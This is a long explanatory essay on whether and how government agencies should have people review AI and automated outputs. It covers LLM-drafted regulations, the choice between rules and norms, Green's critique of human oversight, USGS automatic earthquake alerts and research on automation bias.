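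4. **Keep an open mind.** Due process bars an official with an "unalterably closed mind" from taking part in a decision. Ascher and Lewis know of no case in which a challenger has met this standard. But they think AI might change the analysis, because a badly prompted model may be incapable of admitting that a critical comment has a point.

Ascher and Lewis describe these standards as a minimum and their analysis as provisional. They also concede that full rubber-stamping may never happen. DOGE's former general counsel has written that agencies still need lawyers and policy experts to do substantial work, and the Environmental Protection Agency says people supervise how it processes comments. Ascher and Lewis leave open how the standards would apply when staff do more than rubber-stamp.

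Ascher (2026) calls the arguments against rubber-stamping "reasonable—albeit untested" in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, a response to the Transportation Department's plan to draft regulations with Gemini. The May 2026 ruling against DOGE's cancellation of humanities grants did little to test those arguments, since it rested on free speech and equal protection, according to Ascher's *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (2026).

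### Would a court look behind the text?

In *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, Jones and Ünel doubt that courts would usually ask how an agency used AI. If the agency cites evidence in its final rule, responds to the significant comments and explains the rule coherently, they expect a court to look no further unless something outside the text suggests that the agency relied too heavily on a model. They add that a judge who already distrusts the agency's reasons might count its use of AI against it.

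If they are right, the dam agency could publish a model's text unread and still win in court, as long as the text properly addressed the campsite owner's comment. If it didn't, the agency would lose even if people had written every word. The existing duties would give agencies a reason to publish a well-argued document, but only an indirect reason to have someone review it. This is a serious weakness, because language models are very good at producing text that looks well argued.

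Some supporters therefore want more explicit rules. Aida, in *Ticking the Boxes*, suggests requiring agencies to disclose when they use AI in notice and comment, and perhaps which models and prompts they used. Skerry wants mandatory disclosure and human verification, although Public Citizen would prefer to keep AI out of rulemaking entirely. Ascher argues that the APA may already require some disclosure but admits it might not cover every use.

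They would also have to settle what a rule should demand of officials. Dooling argues that officials who have a duty to give reasons cannot outsource writing them, even if they edit the draft afterwards, because they may too easily accept its framing. On this view, the dam agency would breach its duty by starting from a model's draft, however carefully its staff checked it.

Coglianese, in *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, cares more about whether the agency can show that its tool is reliable. He agrees that the EPA could not tighten its ozone limit from 70 to 60 parts per billion just because ChatGPT recommended it. But he thinks that an agency could lawfully rely on a tool it had shown to outperform people, and that deliberately refusing to use such a tool would almost certainly be arbitrary.

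For now, the two views differ less in practice than they might seem to. The EPA sets basically one national standard per pollutant, so it has no long run of similar decisions to test a model on. Coglianese concludes that officials would still have to compare the options and their consequences much as they do today. For repetitive tasks, such as sorting comments by topic, an agency could test a tool properly, and his approach would then allow much more automation than Dooling's.

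Orbea and Froude, in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, propose a sliding scale. Courts would examine AI use more closely if Congress had left the agency broad discretion, if the AI did substantive drafting or analysis, or if the subject affected rights or safety. They would examine the siren repeal closely for the last two reasons. They would give less scrutiny to the use of a model that only found documents in the agency's files.

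### Supervising a model like a junior employee

None of this covers how officials should review a draft. Ascher's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, an essay published at Harvard in April 2026, suggests that agencies borrow from the way they supervise junior staff. He compares language models to law clerks, junior attorneys and research assistants, who can be diligent and well informed but still make mistakes. A manager should not send out a new clerk's memo without checking it, and should check more carefully when an error would do more harm.

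Ascher argues that an agency should use no more model text than its staff can review. If three lawyers can each properly check twenty pages a day, their office should use at most sixty pages of model text a day, even if the model could write six thousand.

He also advises against using a model where checking its answer would take as much work as producing one. A lawyer can read a single case and decide whether the model has applied it correctly, but she would more or less have to redo the research to confirm that a rule is consistent with every relevant precedent. Summaries of thousands of comments may have the same problem. An agency could test a model on comments from an old rulemaking and compare its summary with the one staff wrote then. It could also check whether the model identifies a sample of new comments that staff have independently judged significant.

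He suggests extra review by senior staff when a model's work directly shapes the substance of a regulation. Reviewers should also see the prompts. If an official had asked the model to "explain why sirens are unnecessary", that would help explain why it didn't mention the campsite.

The comparison with a junior employee makes the model look better than it is in some ways. A junior employee whose manager tells her to rebut every comment might develop qualms while drafting, as Aida points out, whereas a model may well do as it is told. Agency staff also swear an oath and have whistleblower protections, which Salem notes do not apply to AI. Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations* quotes Mike Horton, the Transportation Department's former acting chief AI officer, who compared using Gemini to draft regulations to "having a high school intern that's doing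 your rulemaking". These differences suggest that a model's draft needs more review than a good junior lawyer's.

Ascher does not claim that courts could enforce his principles. They would bind an agency only if Congress, OMB or the agency itself put them into a rule.

### Can a rule require more than a signature?

A common objection is that rules produce compliance only on paper. Aida describes a hypothetical housing department that uses AI to draft a proposal, analyse the comments and write the replies, and has a person review each draft. The replies might be longer and more individual than before, so the public would think the department was paying closer attention, though perhaps no official had read even the best comments in full.

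Lawmakers can make matters worse by adding a person and assuming that this solves the problem. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". But they also note that law already regularly affects whether people stay in the loop, often in problematic ways. If lawmakers decline to write a review rule, what officials do will therefore still depend on other laws as well as on their own good sense.

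Supporters of binding rules reply that the objection applies to vague rules, and that a rule can specify the reviewer's time, competence and power to reject. The EU's AI Act already covers competence and authority, although it sets no minimum time. A rule for the dam agency could require an engineer who did not work on the draft to read every technical comment in full. It could give her two weeks, let her send the text back and make the agency record what she changed, so DOGE's 12 minutes would clearly breach it.

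Still, a rule that allows two weeks for review doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will use the time to review carefully. Ascher accepts that staff with enough time may defer to the model anyway or grow complacent. An auditor could check whether the engineer had ever sent a draft back. If she hadn't, the auditor would have to read some of the drafts to find out whether they had been good enough to approve.

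## The case for norms and agency judgment

An auditor deciding whether the engineer should have approved the drafts has to use professional judgment, because no rule defines a good enough draft. People who favour norms would rely on such judgment from the start. They think an agency should explain the purpose of review to its staff, train them well, and let them decide how closely to check each output. They can draw on an older debate about when a detailed rule is worth writing and on research into how agencies control their own staff, though little of this work concerns software.

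### Two reviewers for everything

Suppose a federal benefits office requires two people to review every automated output. Each week its software drafts 300 summaries of internal meetings and 60 letters refusing benefits. A careful check takes 10 minutes for a summary and 40 minutes for a refusal, because the reviewer has to read the claimant's file. With two reviewers for each, the summaries take 100 hours a week and the refusals take 80, but the office has only 120 hours of reviewers' time.

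If the office shortens every check by the same proportion, each reviewer gets less than 27 minutes for a refusal, and more than half of all reviewing time still goes on the summaries. A mistake in a refusal can leave someone unable to pay the rent, whereas a mistake in a summary usually means that a colleague sends round a correction.

Without the rule, the person who ran each meeting could skim the summary for two minutes, which would take 10 hours a week in all. Two caseworkers could then spend the full 40 minutes each on every refusal, and the office would have 30 hours left to phone claimants whose files lack a document.

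Rules go wrong in this way because they are generalisations and fit some cases badly, as the legal philosopher Schauer explains in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991). A minimum driving age of sixteen is over-inclusive because it bars some careful fifteen-year-olds, and under-inclusive because it lets some reckless seventeen-year-olds drive. A rule is likely to fit worse when it covers a larger category, and "every automated output" is a very large category.

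The two-reviewer rule requires more review than the summaries need, and it can still fail to give the refusals the review they need. If a refusal depends on a medical report, two caseworkers may both miss something that one doctor would have noticed.

On Schauer's account, a requirement for a second reviewer is only a rule of thumb if staff skip it whenever it seems pointless. It is a rule if they follow it even where it doesn't serve its purpose. He also describes a middle position, "rule-sensitive particularism", in which people decide each case on its merits but count the value of having a rule as one consideration. A caseworker might think a particular refusal doesn't need a second review but ask for one anyway because claimants ought to be able to count on it. Defenders of norms probably hope for something close to this from a good professional.

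Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) argues that rules have a significant role, partly because they settle who has the power to decide. As DeCew explains in a review of the book, Schauer doesn't regard a badly fitting rule as defective, but the bad fit raises the question of whether to keep or revise the rule. The benefits office, for example, could revise its rule to cover only refusals.

### When a detailed rule is worth the cost

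Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice between rules and standards as a matter of cost. He distinguishes them by when somebody works out what they require. The lawmaker decides in advance what a rule requires, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, while a standard such as "drive safely" leaves drivers to predict what it requires and a court or an official to decide afterwards.

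His distinction is about how specific a requirement is, not who can enforce it. M-25-21's requirement for "suitable" oversight is a standard in his sense, although it binds agencies. The flood agency's slide about gauges that had not moved for 24 hours was a norm, but it was as precise as a speed limit.

Rules usually cost more to write, because somebody has to study the problem first. Standards usually cost more to apply, because people have to work out what they mean each time. A rule is therefore the cheaper option if people will apply it often enough. In simplified form, the break-even point is:

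number of outputs = extra cost of writing the rule ÷ saving per output

Suppose a detailed review rule takes 200 hours longer to write than a one-line standard and saves a review team five minutes of deliberation on each output. The time saved would equal the extra drafting time after 2,400 outputs. The benefits office would reach that number in 40 weeks with its refusals, but would need 600 years with a report it publishes four times a year.

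This calculation supports norms for rare and varied outputs, such as one-off reports, but it supports a rule for the refusals. Another reason for rules, according to Kaplow, is that people are more likely to act on a requirement if they can easily find out what it means. A new caseworker can follow "two reviewers, 40 minutes each" on her first morning, but she may need months to learn what her colleagues mean by a proper review.

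He also points out that rules don't have to be simple, and many objections to rules are about crude ones. The office could require two caseworkers for an ordinary refusal, a caseworker and a doctor for one that depends on medical evidence, and no reviewer for a meeting summary.

Defenders of norms can reply that even a long list will miss something. Suppose a meeting summary states that a claimant has withdrawn her claim, when she only asked for more time, and a clerk closes her file. The person who ran the meeting would spot the mistake, but the rule doesn't require anyone to check summaries. Schauer calls this problem "open texture". A rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly can still give a bad result in circumstances its writers didn't imagine.

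### Changing tools and the people who use them

New software creates such circumstances regularly. Suppose the flood agency turns its old training slide about stuck gauges into a rule. The vendor then updates the software to replace suspicious readings with estimates. The estimates rise and fall a little, so no gauge ever looks stuck, and the analyst can follow the rule every Monday without finding a stuck gauge. If the agency had asked her to make sure residents could safely rely on the page, she would have had more reason to ask where the numbers came from.

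Frequent model updates also make detailed rules more expensive. If the benefits office's vendor replaces its model every six months, and each new model makes different mistakes, the office will have to rewrite its review rule after about 1,560 refusals, fewer than the 2,400 needed to justify the cost.

But this applies mainly to rules about what a reviewer should look for. A rule that gives the dam agency's engineer two weeks to review a draft and the power to reject it would make just as much sense with next year's model. Legislators could set the reviewer's time and authority and let the people who use the software write the checklist.

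Reviewers may also apply a standard better if they consider it their own. An analyst who once traced a wrong rating to a jammed sensor knows that an unchanging reading can mean a broken gauge, so she would probably also be suspicious of a gauge that flickered between two values for three days. Someone filling in a form that asks "Has any gauge stayed the same for 24 hours?" could truthfully answer no and not investigate the gauge.

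Military work, though quite different from checking software, offers some support for this idea. Metzger and Stack's *Internal Administrative Law* (2017) cites Laura Dickinson's book on military outsourcing, which emphasises that rules and norms are a more effective check when people internalise them than when outsiders impose controls. One of her examples is the US military's practice of placing its lawyers inside command structures. A lawyer who works beside a commander can raise a concern before an operation, whereas a court would hear about it afterwards.

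### How an agency can bind itself

Metzger and Stack also argue that a requirement can constrain an agency even if no court enforces it. They use "internal administrative law" to mean the directives, guidance and management structures that agencies use to control their staff and presidents use to control agencies. Columbia Law School's *Why ‘Internal Administrative Law’ is Law* describes these as the policies and playbooks agencies rely on. They include the manual that US workplace safety inspectors follow, the procedure by which federal prosecutors get permission to seek a wiretap, and requirements that several units sign off on a decision.

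An agency's internal rules can also be unwritten. Metzger and Stack revive a 1903 treatise by Bruce Wyman, who thought settled practices inside a department could have the "force of law" there. They give recusal at the Supreme Court as a modern example of a legal duty without an outside enforcer. Justices must step aside from a case if they are biased towards one of the parties, and they try to comply even though no one can review their decisions.

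Most such directives work through the agency's hierarchy. Suppose the head of the flood agency orders that a hydrologist must approve any page that lowers a county's rating. A resident probably couldn't sue over a missing approval, but the analyst's manager could send the page back and, if it kept happening, mention it in the analyst's annual appraisal. According to Metzger and Stack, junior officials consider themselves obliged to follow orders like this even when they disagree.

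A manager also has advantages over a judge. Courts review only "final" agency actions, often years later, and most agency decisions never reach them. The manager is there every week and can teach and persuade people as well as correct them. Walker and a co-author likewise argue in a Hastings Law Journal essay that agencies can use internal law to guard against their own abuses. The essay draws on the work of the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedure.

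Senior officials can also use money as leverage. OMB influences agencies through the budget process, and an agency head could similarly refuse to renew a team's software licence until the team showed that it was reviewing the output. Reviewers also have professional reputations to protect. A hydrologist who approves a page with an obviously jammed gauge may lose the respect of colleagues who would recognise the fault.

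Breaking an internal norm can have consequences in court. The Food and Drug Administration departed from its usual internal procedure when it considered whether to allow sales of Plan B, an emergency contraceptive, without a prescription. Metzger and Stack, citing Lisa Heinzerling, note that the departure led judges to examine the decision more closely.

All of this constrains junior staff much more than their leaders. Metzger and Stack concede that it is "more debatable" how far internal law binds leaders, who often depart from established policy. The head of the flood agency could cancel the hydrologist's approval with a second order. On Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, a review of their article warns against dismissing what might go wrong under weaker external constraints as merely "the possibility of abuse".

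### Proportionality in US policy

The US government has adopted part of this view. In M-25-21, the Executive Office of the President reminds agencies that safeguards should be "proportionate to the anticipated risk" of each use. Agency heads must be able to delegate risk acceptance, and agencies must let trained and accountable officials "at the lowest appropriate level" assess and accept risks. Where possible, agencies should also streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks.

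In the benefits office, the head of the team that runs the meetings might take only an afternoon to accept the risk of using software to summarize them. Using software for refusals would probably be high-impact, so the office would also have to follow the memo's minimum practices for that use.

The advantage of delegating is that a local manager knows which errors do harm, but she may also have a backlog to clear, and a low estimate of the risk would help her clear it. The memo offers some protection, since the agency's chief AI officer can at any time overrule a decision that a use is not high-impact, though the officer would need a reason to look at that decision.

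### When money is short

The main objection to norms is that managers use their discretion most when money is short. Suppose the benefits office loses a third of its reviewing time, leaving 80 hours a week. Its informal arrangement takes 90, so the manager decides that one reviewer is enough for refusals of small payments. She hasn't broken any rule, and her decision may be reasonable given the hours she has. But small payments often go to people who can least afford to lose them, and she can reduce review again after the next cut.

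If the rule were binding, she would have to break it, get a waiver or ask for more money. The rule would help her ask for money, because she could tell the budget office that the law requires 80 hours a week for refusals alone. If she had only a norm, the budget office could ask her to be flexible.

Defenders of norms can answer that an agency can publish its norms and let outsiders audit them. The office could state on its website that two caseworkers each spend 40 minutes reviewing every refusal. Every quarter, reviewers from another office could recheck fifty refusals and publish what they found. A legislator or journalist would then see when the office cut the number of caseworkers from two to one. M-25-21 already requires some such openness, including public compliance plans every two years until 2036. Metzger and Stack point out that the Administrative Procedure Act also requires agencies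 to publish their internal law, while exempting it from notice and comment.

They also identify a problem with this answer, which is that the more mandatory an internal directive sounds, the more likely courts are to treat it as grounds for reviewing what the agency did. Agencies therefore have a reason to write in general terms and to deny that they are limiting their staff's discretion. The benefits office's lawyers might well change "two caseworkers, 40 minutes each" to "appropriate review", which would give an auditor very little to check against.

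The quarterly audit also costs money, so the budget cut that removed the second reviewer might end it too. The office could avoid this if someone else paid for the audit and decided what the office had to publish, but its norm would then have much of what makes a rule binding.

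## The case against relying on item-by-item review

Supporters of binding rules and supporters of norms disagree about how to get agencies to review their outputs, but they generally agree that a careful check is worth having where mistakes do harm. Ben Green of the University of Michigan doubts this because he thinks human review mostly gives false assurance, and he wants agencies to meet a much stricter standard before they adopt software at all. Some officials object on practical grounds that checking each item costs too much or takes too long. They would let software run within technical limits while staff monitor it.

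These critics' proposals would have conflicting effects. Green's would probably keep some systems out of service, while the officials' approach would let more of them run unattended.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight. Twenty-three were laws or bills, and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned controversial American risk scores. Judges use some of these scores in criminal cases, and child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use others to decide which families to investigate. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment when the software produces a particular result. This covers a caseworker who reads a refusal of benefits, but not a committee that decides whether to buy the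 software.

He sorted the documents by their approach and found a weakness in each:

| What the policy does | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricts decisions made "solely" by software | 20 | GDPR, Article 22 | A token reviewer is enough to avoid the restriction |
| Stresses human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive | People are bad at choosing which outputs to override |
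| Requires "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's 2020 law on facial recognition | No policy defines "meaningful", and its usual ingredients don't reliably improve decisions |

Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions often change nothing, according to Green, because a person already makes the final decision in most high-stakes settings. Many of these laws also let people ask for human intervention after a decision. A claimant who has just lost her benefits would have to know about this right, use it and wait for the result.

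The documents that call for "meaningful" input suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the software, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information. Green replies that judges can already overrule risk scores and often do so in harmful ways, that explanations can make people trust wrong outputs more, and that automation bias persists after training. But he cites one encouraging case, in which staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their tool's errors.

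Green also thinks the task itself is badly designed. An agency adopts software because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. He argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one.

This argument is convincing for a score that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again, because a judge can't look up the answer and may have little information that would show the score is wrong. It is less convincing for the flood page, because the analyst could phone the county. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions about people, so it may apply less to reviewers who can check a fact.

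### How review can protect a bad system

Green also objects that a promise of human review makes people less likely to question the software. His main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. The court worried about errors and bias but allowed judges to consider the scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score.

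Green finds this reasoning circular. If the score must not change the sentence, judges have no reason to look at it. If it may change the sentence, the court still has to decide whether the score is good enough, even if it tells judges to be careful.

The same promise can protect the people who chose the software. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and his commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they put the system into use. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise warns against "scapegoating" reviewers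 for failures often outside their control.

Green would object to relying on item-by-item review even if reviewers made no mistakes. If a city uses facial recognition to watch its residents, a reviewer who catches every false match makes the surveillance more accurate. People who object to the surveillance itself would find it harder to get the city to stop.

### Approving the system before anyone uses it

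Green would replace reliance on human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. Before an agency adopts software for high-stakes decisions, it would have to justify the choice in writing, show that any planned human review works, and get public approval.

Suppose the benefits office wants software to draft its refusals. It would first ask whether governments should prohibit this use, however accurate the software. Green puts police facial recognition in this category, but a benefits tool would probably fall outside it.

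The office would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the software is. Checking whether a claimant's income exceeds a fixed limit needs little discretion, so well-tested software could do most of the checking. Deciding whether someone is too ill to work needs a lot, and if the software were also untrustworthy, Green would leave the decision entirely to people. If the software were trustworthy but the decision needed a lot of discretion, or the software were untrustworthy but the decision needed little, he would also leave it to people unless tests showed that the software helped them.

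Those tests are the most original part of the proposal. Green wants agencies to study people and software together, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the staff who would do the job. The office might give its caseworkers 200 old files with draft refusals, 20 of them wrong, and compare their decisions with those of caseworkers who had no drafts. If the caseworkers with drafts caught only three of the 20 errors, the office could not claim that their review made the software safe. None of the policies Green surveyed required such a test before deployment.

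Finally, the office would publish its report and wait for approval. For cities, Green points to a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's permission to use surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could use something like notice and comment. The office would also have to keep monitoring its reviewers once the software was in use.

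Arthur Sidney, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, warns in FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* that a reviewer's role may be only a formality. He therefore wants agencies to decide, before they deploy a system, which named officials can suspend it.

### What happened without reviewers in Michigan

The best evidence against Green may come from Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, whose case Crootof and colleagues describe. Its software, MIDAS, flagged people for fraud and sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many never checked. If they didn't reply, it began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed the case.

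Of every thousand people accused, 930 were falsely accused when no one reviewed the case, and 440 when someone did. This comparison is not an experiment, and the reviewed cases may have been easier to get right, but the gap is so large that the reviewers probably made some difference. After a class-action lawsuit, the state promised to involve a person in every fraud determination.

Green could fairly reply that nobody should have switched on a system with a 93% error rate, and that a process that wrongly accuses 440 people in a thousand even after review is a disgrace. A proper test might well have kept MIDAS out of service. But for people whose state was already using it, a mediocre reviewer was much better than none.

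Institutional oversight could also decay the way review does. A council might read one report a year closely, but would probably read less closely if forty arrived before a single meeting. No approval process can predict specific equipment failures either, such as which river gauge will jam. Green doesn't propose to abolish human review, and his argument is strongest against agencies that offer it as their only safeguard.

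### Nine reasons to have a person there

Both sides of this argument mostly judge reviewers by whether they improve decisions. Crootof and colleagues point out that policymakers may want a person in the loop for other reasons, and rarely say which. They list nine roles:

- Correction: fixing factual errors, adapting a decision to unusual circumstances, or countering bias.
- Resilience: taking over or stopping the system when it breaks down.
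- Justification: giving reasons that the person affected can understand or contest.
- Dignity: treating that person as more than a data point.
- Accountability: being someone who can bear responsibility, fairly or not.
- Standing in: showing that somebody has done something about the risk.
- Friction: slowing the system down.
- "Warm body": keeping a human job.
- Interface: helping people to use the system.

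A caseworker might fill several of these roles in one morning, but they have different requirements. She can correct a refusal only if she has the power to change it. She can explain one without that power, as long as she understands how the software reached it. If her employer only wants somebody to blame, she needs neither the power nor the understanding.

The list limits what Green's evidence can prove. A caseworker who misses most of the software's errors might still explain a refusal well enough for the claimant to appeal. But the office would then have to say that it employs her to explain decisions, and it would need another way to make its refusals accurate. Crootof and colleagues recommend that lawmakers state the reviewer's intended role, because otherwise nobody can judge whether the reviewer is succeeding.

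Critics of relying on item-by-item review want lawmakers to regulate the whole system, including the design of the software and the organisation around it. US railway rules already do this for automatic train controls. Designers must ensure that the system warns the operator in time to act and explains what it has done. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so that they can later compare them with what happened. A benefits office could similarly record that it expects a caseworker to catch, say, four errors in five, and then check whether this happens.

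### The Agriculture Department official who called review "untenable"

One argument against item-by-item review is that agencies may lack the resources for it, however good their reviewers are. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference in Washington that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because government no longer had the resources. He said cuts had left the department without enough staff or contract support. He wants AI tools to do the work "and then report back to us" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

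Rojas attached conditions. He said AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, should have "minimal privileges, minimal role". An agency should let them run without a person only if it has a very good framework for managing risk, has analysed its networks and has a buffer zone between its internal systems and the internet. It should also monitor its networks and tools continuously, using "zero-trust" security, which checks every request for access, even from inside the network. He admitted his department was still developing this approach and said vendors would have to improve their products.

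He was one official speaking at a conference, and his conditions mostly concern network security. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans in the loop. He compared AI to a gun in a child's hands, where whoever handed it over is still responsible.

Limited permissions work well against some dangers. If the benefits office's software can send letters but cannot open payment records, it cannot redirect anybody's money. But it can still send a wrong refusal, and a security team watching the network would see nothing unusual, because the office permits the software to send refusals.

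The office would therefore also have to monitor the content of the letters. Suppose it sends 60 refusals a week, three of them wrong, and a caseworker checks a random six. This takes her four hours instead of the 40 she would need to check them all. In nearly three weeks out of four, her sample would contain none of the errors. Over a year she would find about 16 errors, enough to show that roughly one refusal in twenty is wrong, but about 140 wrong refusals would still stand.

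This might be acceptable for meeting summaries, but for refusals, many claimants would wrongly lose their benefits while the office gathered evidence about its software. An agency short of reviewers could also follow Ascher's advice and limit the software's output to what its staff can check.

### Earthquake notices that nobody has checked

Earthquake reports make a better case for publishing first, because checking them beforehand would delay information that readers need quickly. According to the USGS's *Why do some earthquakes disappear from the map/list?*, the agency automatically sends most information about earthquakes in the United States to its website and email service if the information meets quality standards. The agency accepts a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Seismologists later look for mistakes, remove false events and send "delete" emails.

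Posting results without waiting for review saves considerable time. USGS's *PubTalk 1/2018* (2018) gives an average of two and a half minutes to process an earthquake in California and post the information. For the larger earthquakes that staff handle, USGS's *National Earthquake Information Center (NEIC)* gives a target of under 20 minutes. A railway company deciding whether to stop its trains would probably prefer a rough estimate immediately to a better one 15 minutes later.

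USGS also marks each estimate on its event pages as "automatic" or "reviewed". For example, *M 5.4*, the page for a 2008 earthquake near Chino Hills, California, lists four reviewed estimates and one automatic one. In its disclaimer for the email service, USGS calls the information provisional and warns that the service is not a robust warning system. USGS used to work differently. An older page told readers that an analyst had reviewed every earthquake on its "quake" list.

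On 21 June 2017 an automatic email alert announced a magnitude 6.8 earthquake off Santa Barbara, California, that had happened in 1925. Route Fifty's *Automation error sends tremors through California* (2017) explains that researchers at the California Institute of Technology had been correcting the earthquake's location in the records, which set off an alert dated 29 June 2025. The event never appeared on the USGS website, according to WSVN's *Fake quake report of major California temblor a false alarm*, and nobody reported feeling a shock that millions should have felt.

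Better automatic checks are the right remedy for some errors that seem to call for human review. Anyone who had read the notice before it went out would probably have questioned its date, which was eight years in the future. But a line of code that rejected future dates would also have stopped it, without delaying any genuine notice.

Labels and quick corrections can also fail. CBS News' *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report* describes dozens of automated tweets prompted by the 2017 notice, and a reader who saw only a tweet might never have seen the disclaimer. In May 2015, automatic systems in northern California misidentified waves from a deep earthquake off Japan as several local earthquakes. The duty seismologist quickly deleted these false events, but USGS's *Errata for Latest Earthquakes* records reports that the email service had not sent out the delete messages. A notice marked "reviewed"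 can also be wrong. An older edition of the *Errata* describes a seismologist who failed to recognise that an event was wrongly located and issued a reviewed version of it. The event was deleted about eleven minutes after the seismologist first responded.

The most serious false alarm came from a different service, ShakeAlert, which sends warnings to phones within seconds so that people can take cover before strong shaking arrives. On 4 December 2025 it warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, but there was no earthquake. Graff (2025), in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*, reports that people hundreds of miles away received phone alerts telling them to drop and hold on to something sturdy. USGS quickly cancelled the warning. ShakeAlert's operations leader told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that it was the first "through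 and through" false alert caused by a problem in the field.

USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the false alert to five seismometers. Faulty communications produced false readings from three of them, a fourth had malfunctioned, and the fifth had picked up local noise. The software's safeguards "proved insufficient", and the agency is working on better ones while keeping the requirement for extremely rapid alerts. It could hardly have a seismologist review each alert before sending it, because a real earthquake might reach people before she had checked the readings.

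The flood agency could not easily use this defence. Its draft waits overnight anyway, so the analyst's hour of review delays readers very little. People also quickly notice a false report of a large earthquake, but they can't tell a wrong "low" flood rating from a correct one until the river rises. A family deciding whether to move the car would still have only the wrong rating to go on, even if the agency labelled the page "unreviewed".

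## Whether reviewers catch errors

Green objects to human review mainly on empirical grounds, because he thinks reviewers seldom catch the errors that matter. Researchers have tested versions of this claim for about thirty years, but mostly outside government. The research began in aviation, and *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) notes that evidence from public administration has only recently started to appear.

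### Missed alarms and false ones

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick ran one of the standard experiments in 1999. They asked students to watch gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some students also had a computer aid that told them when a gauge needed attention. The aid was usually right, but the gauges were always right, so a student who kept reading them didn't need the aid.

When the aid failed to alert students to a problem, they noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. Psychologists call missing such a problem an omission error. The aid also sometimes gave instructions that the gauges showed to be wrong. Students followed these instructions about two-thirds of the time, and doing so is called a commission error.

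The analyst at the flood agency would make an omission error if she missed the jammed gauge because the software hadn't flagged it. She would make a commission error if she followed the software's recommendation to lower a county's rating even though the county engineer had just told her the river was rising.

A 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, mostly of medical studies, pooled some of the results and found that wrong advice made a wrong decision 26% more likely. If doctors working alone misjudged 20 cases in 100, they would misjudge about 25 with wrong advice. So automation bias is real, but on this estimate most people who would have been right without the software are still right when its advice is wrong.

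### A prediction about a teacher

The best-known experiments on public decisions come from the Netherlands. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked people to imagine deciding which teacher's contract a school should not renew. Participants saw a prediction that one teacher would perform poorly, along with evidence that contradicted it. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

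Two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, produced no evidence of automation bias, measured by comparing responses to an algorithm with responses to an expert. If 40% of each group had followed bad advice despite the other evidence, the results would still have shown no automation bias. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people didn't defer to the algorithm more than to an expert, but much weaker evidence that they would catch an algorithm's mistakes.

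The second experiment also varied the teacher's apparent ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits a stereotype. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.

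Selective adherence matters because it can make the final decisions unfair even when the software's errors affect groups equally. Say the benefits office's software wrongly refuses ten claimants from the majority and ten from a minority. If the caseworker corrects six of the majority refusals and three of the minority ones, four majority claimants and seven minority claimants are still wrongly refused. Something like this seems to happen in American courts. Green cites research showing that judges often make harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score.

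The third experiment is the most relevant here because its 1,345 participants were civil servants. They showed no automation bias either, and no selective adherence. The experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to investigate parents who claimed childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

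That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. Civil servants may be better at this than the general public, or more careful about how they answer a survey. If the scandal does explain the result, its effect may well wear off as officials forget it or retire.

### The four-hundredth refusal

The Dutch participants each considered a hypothetical case with no backlog waiting, unlike a caseworker who has already read 399 draft refusals this month. In a 2023 conference paper, *The Problem of the Automation Bias in the Public Sector*, the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier argues that the risk of automation bias increases when people routinely make many similar decisions. Her example is software that suggests job placements. She also points out that such software has a "leverage effect", because it influences decisions about far more people than any single official would.

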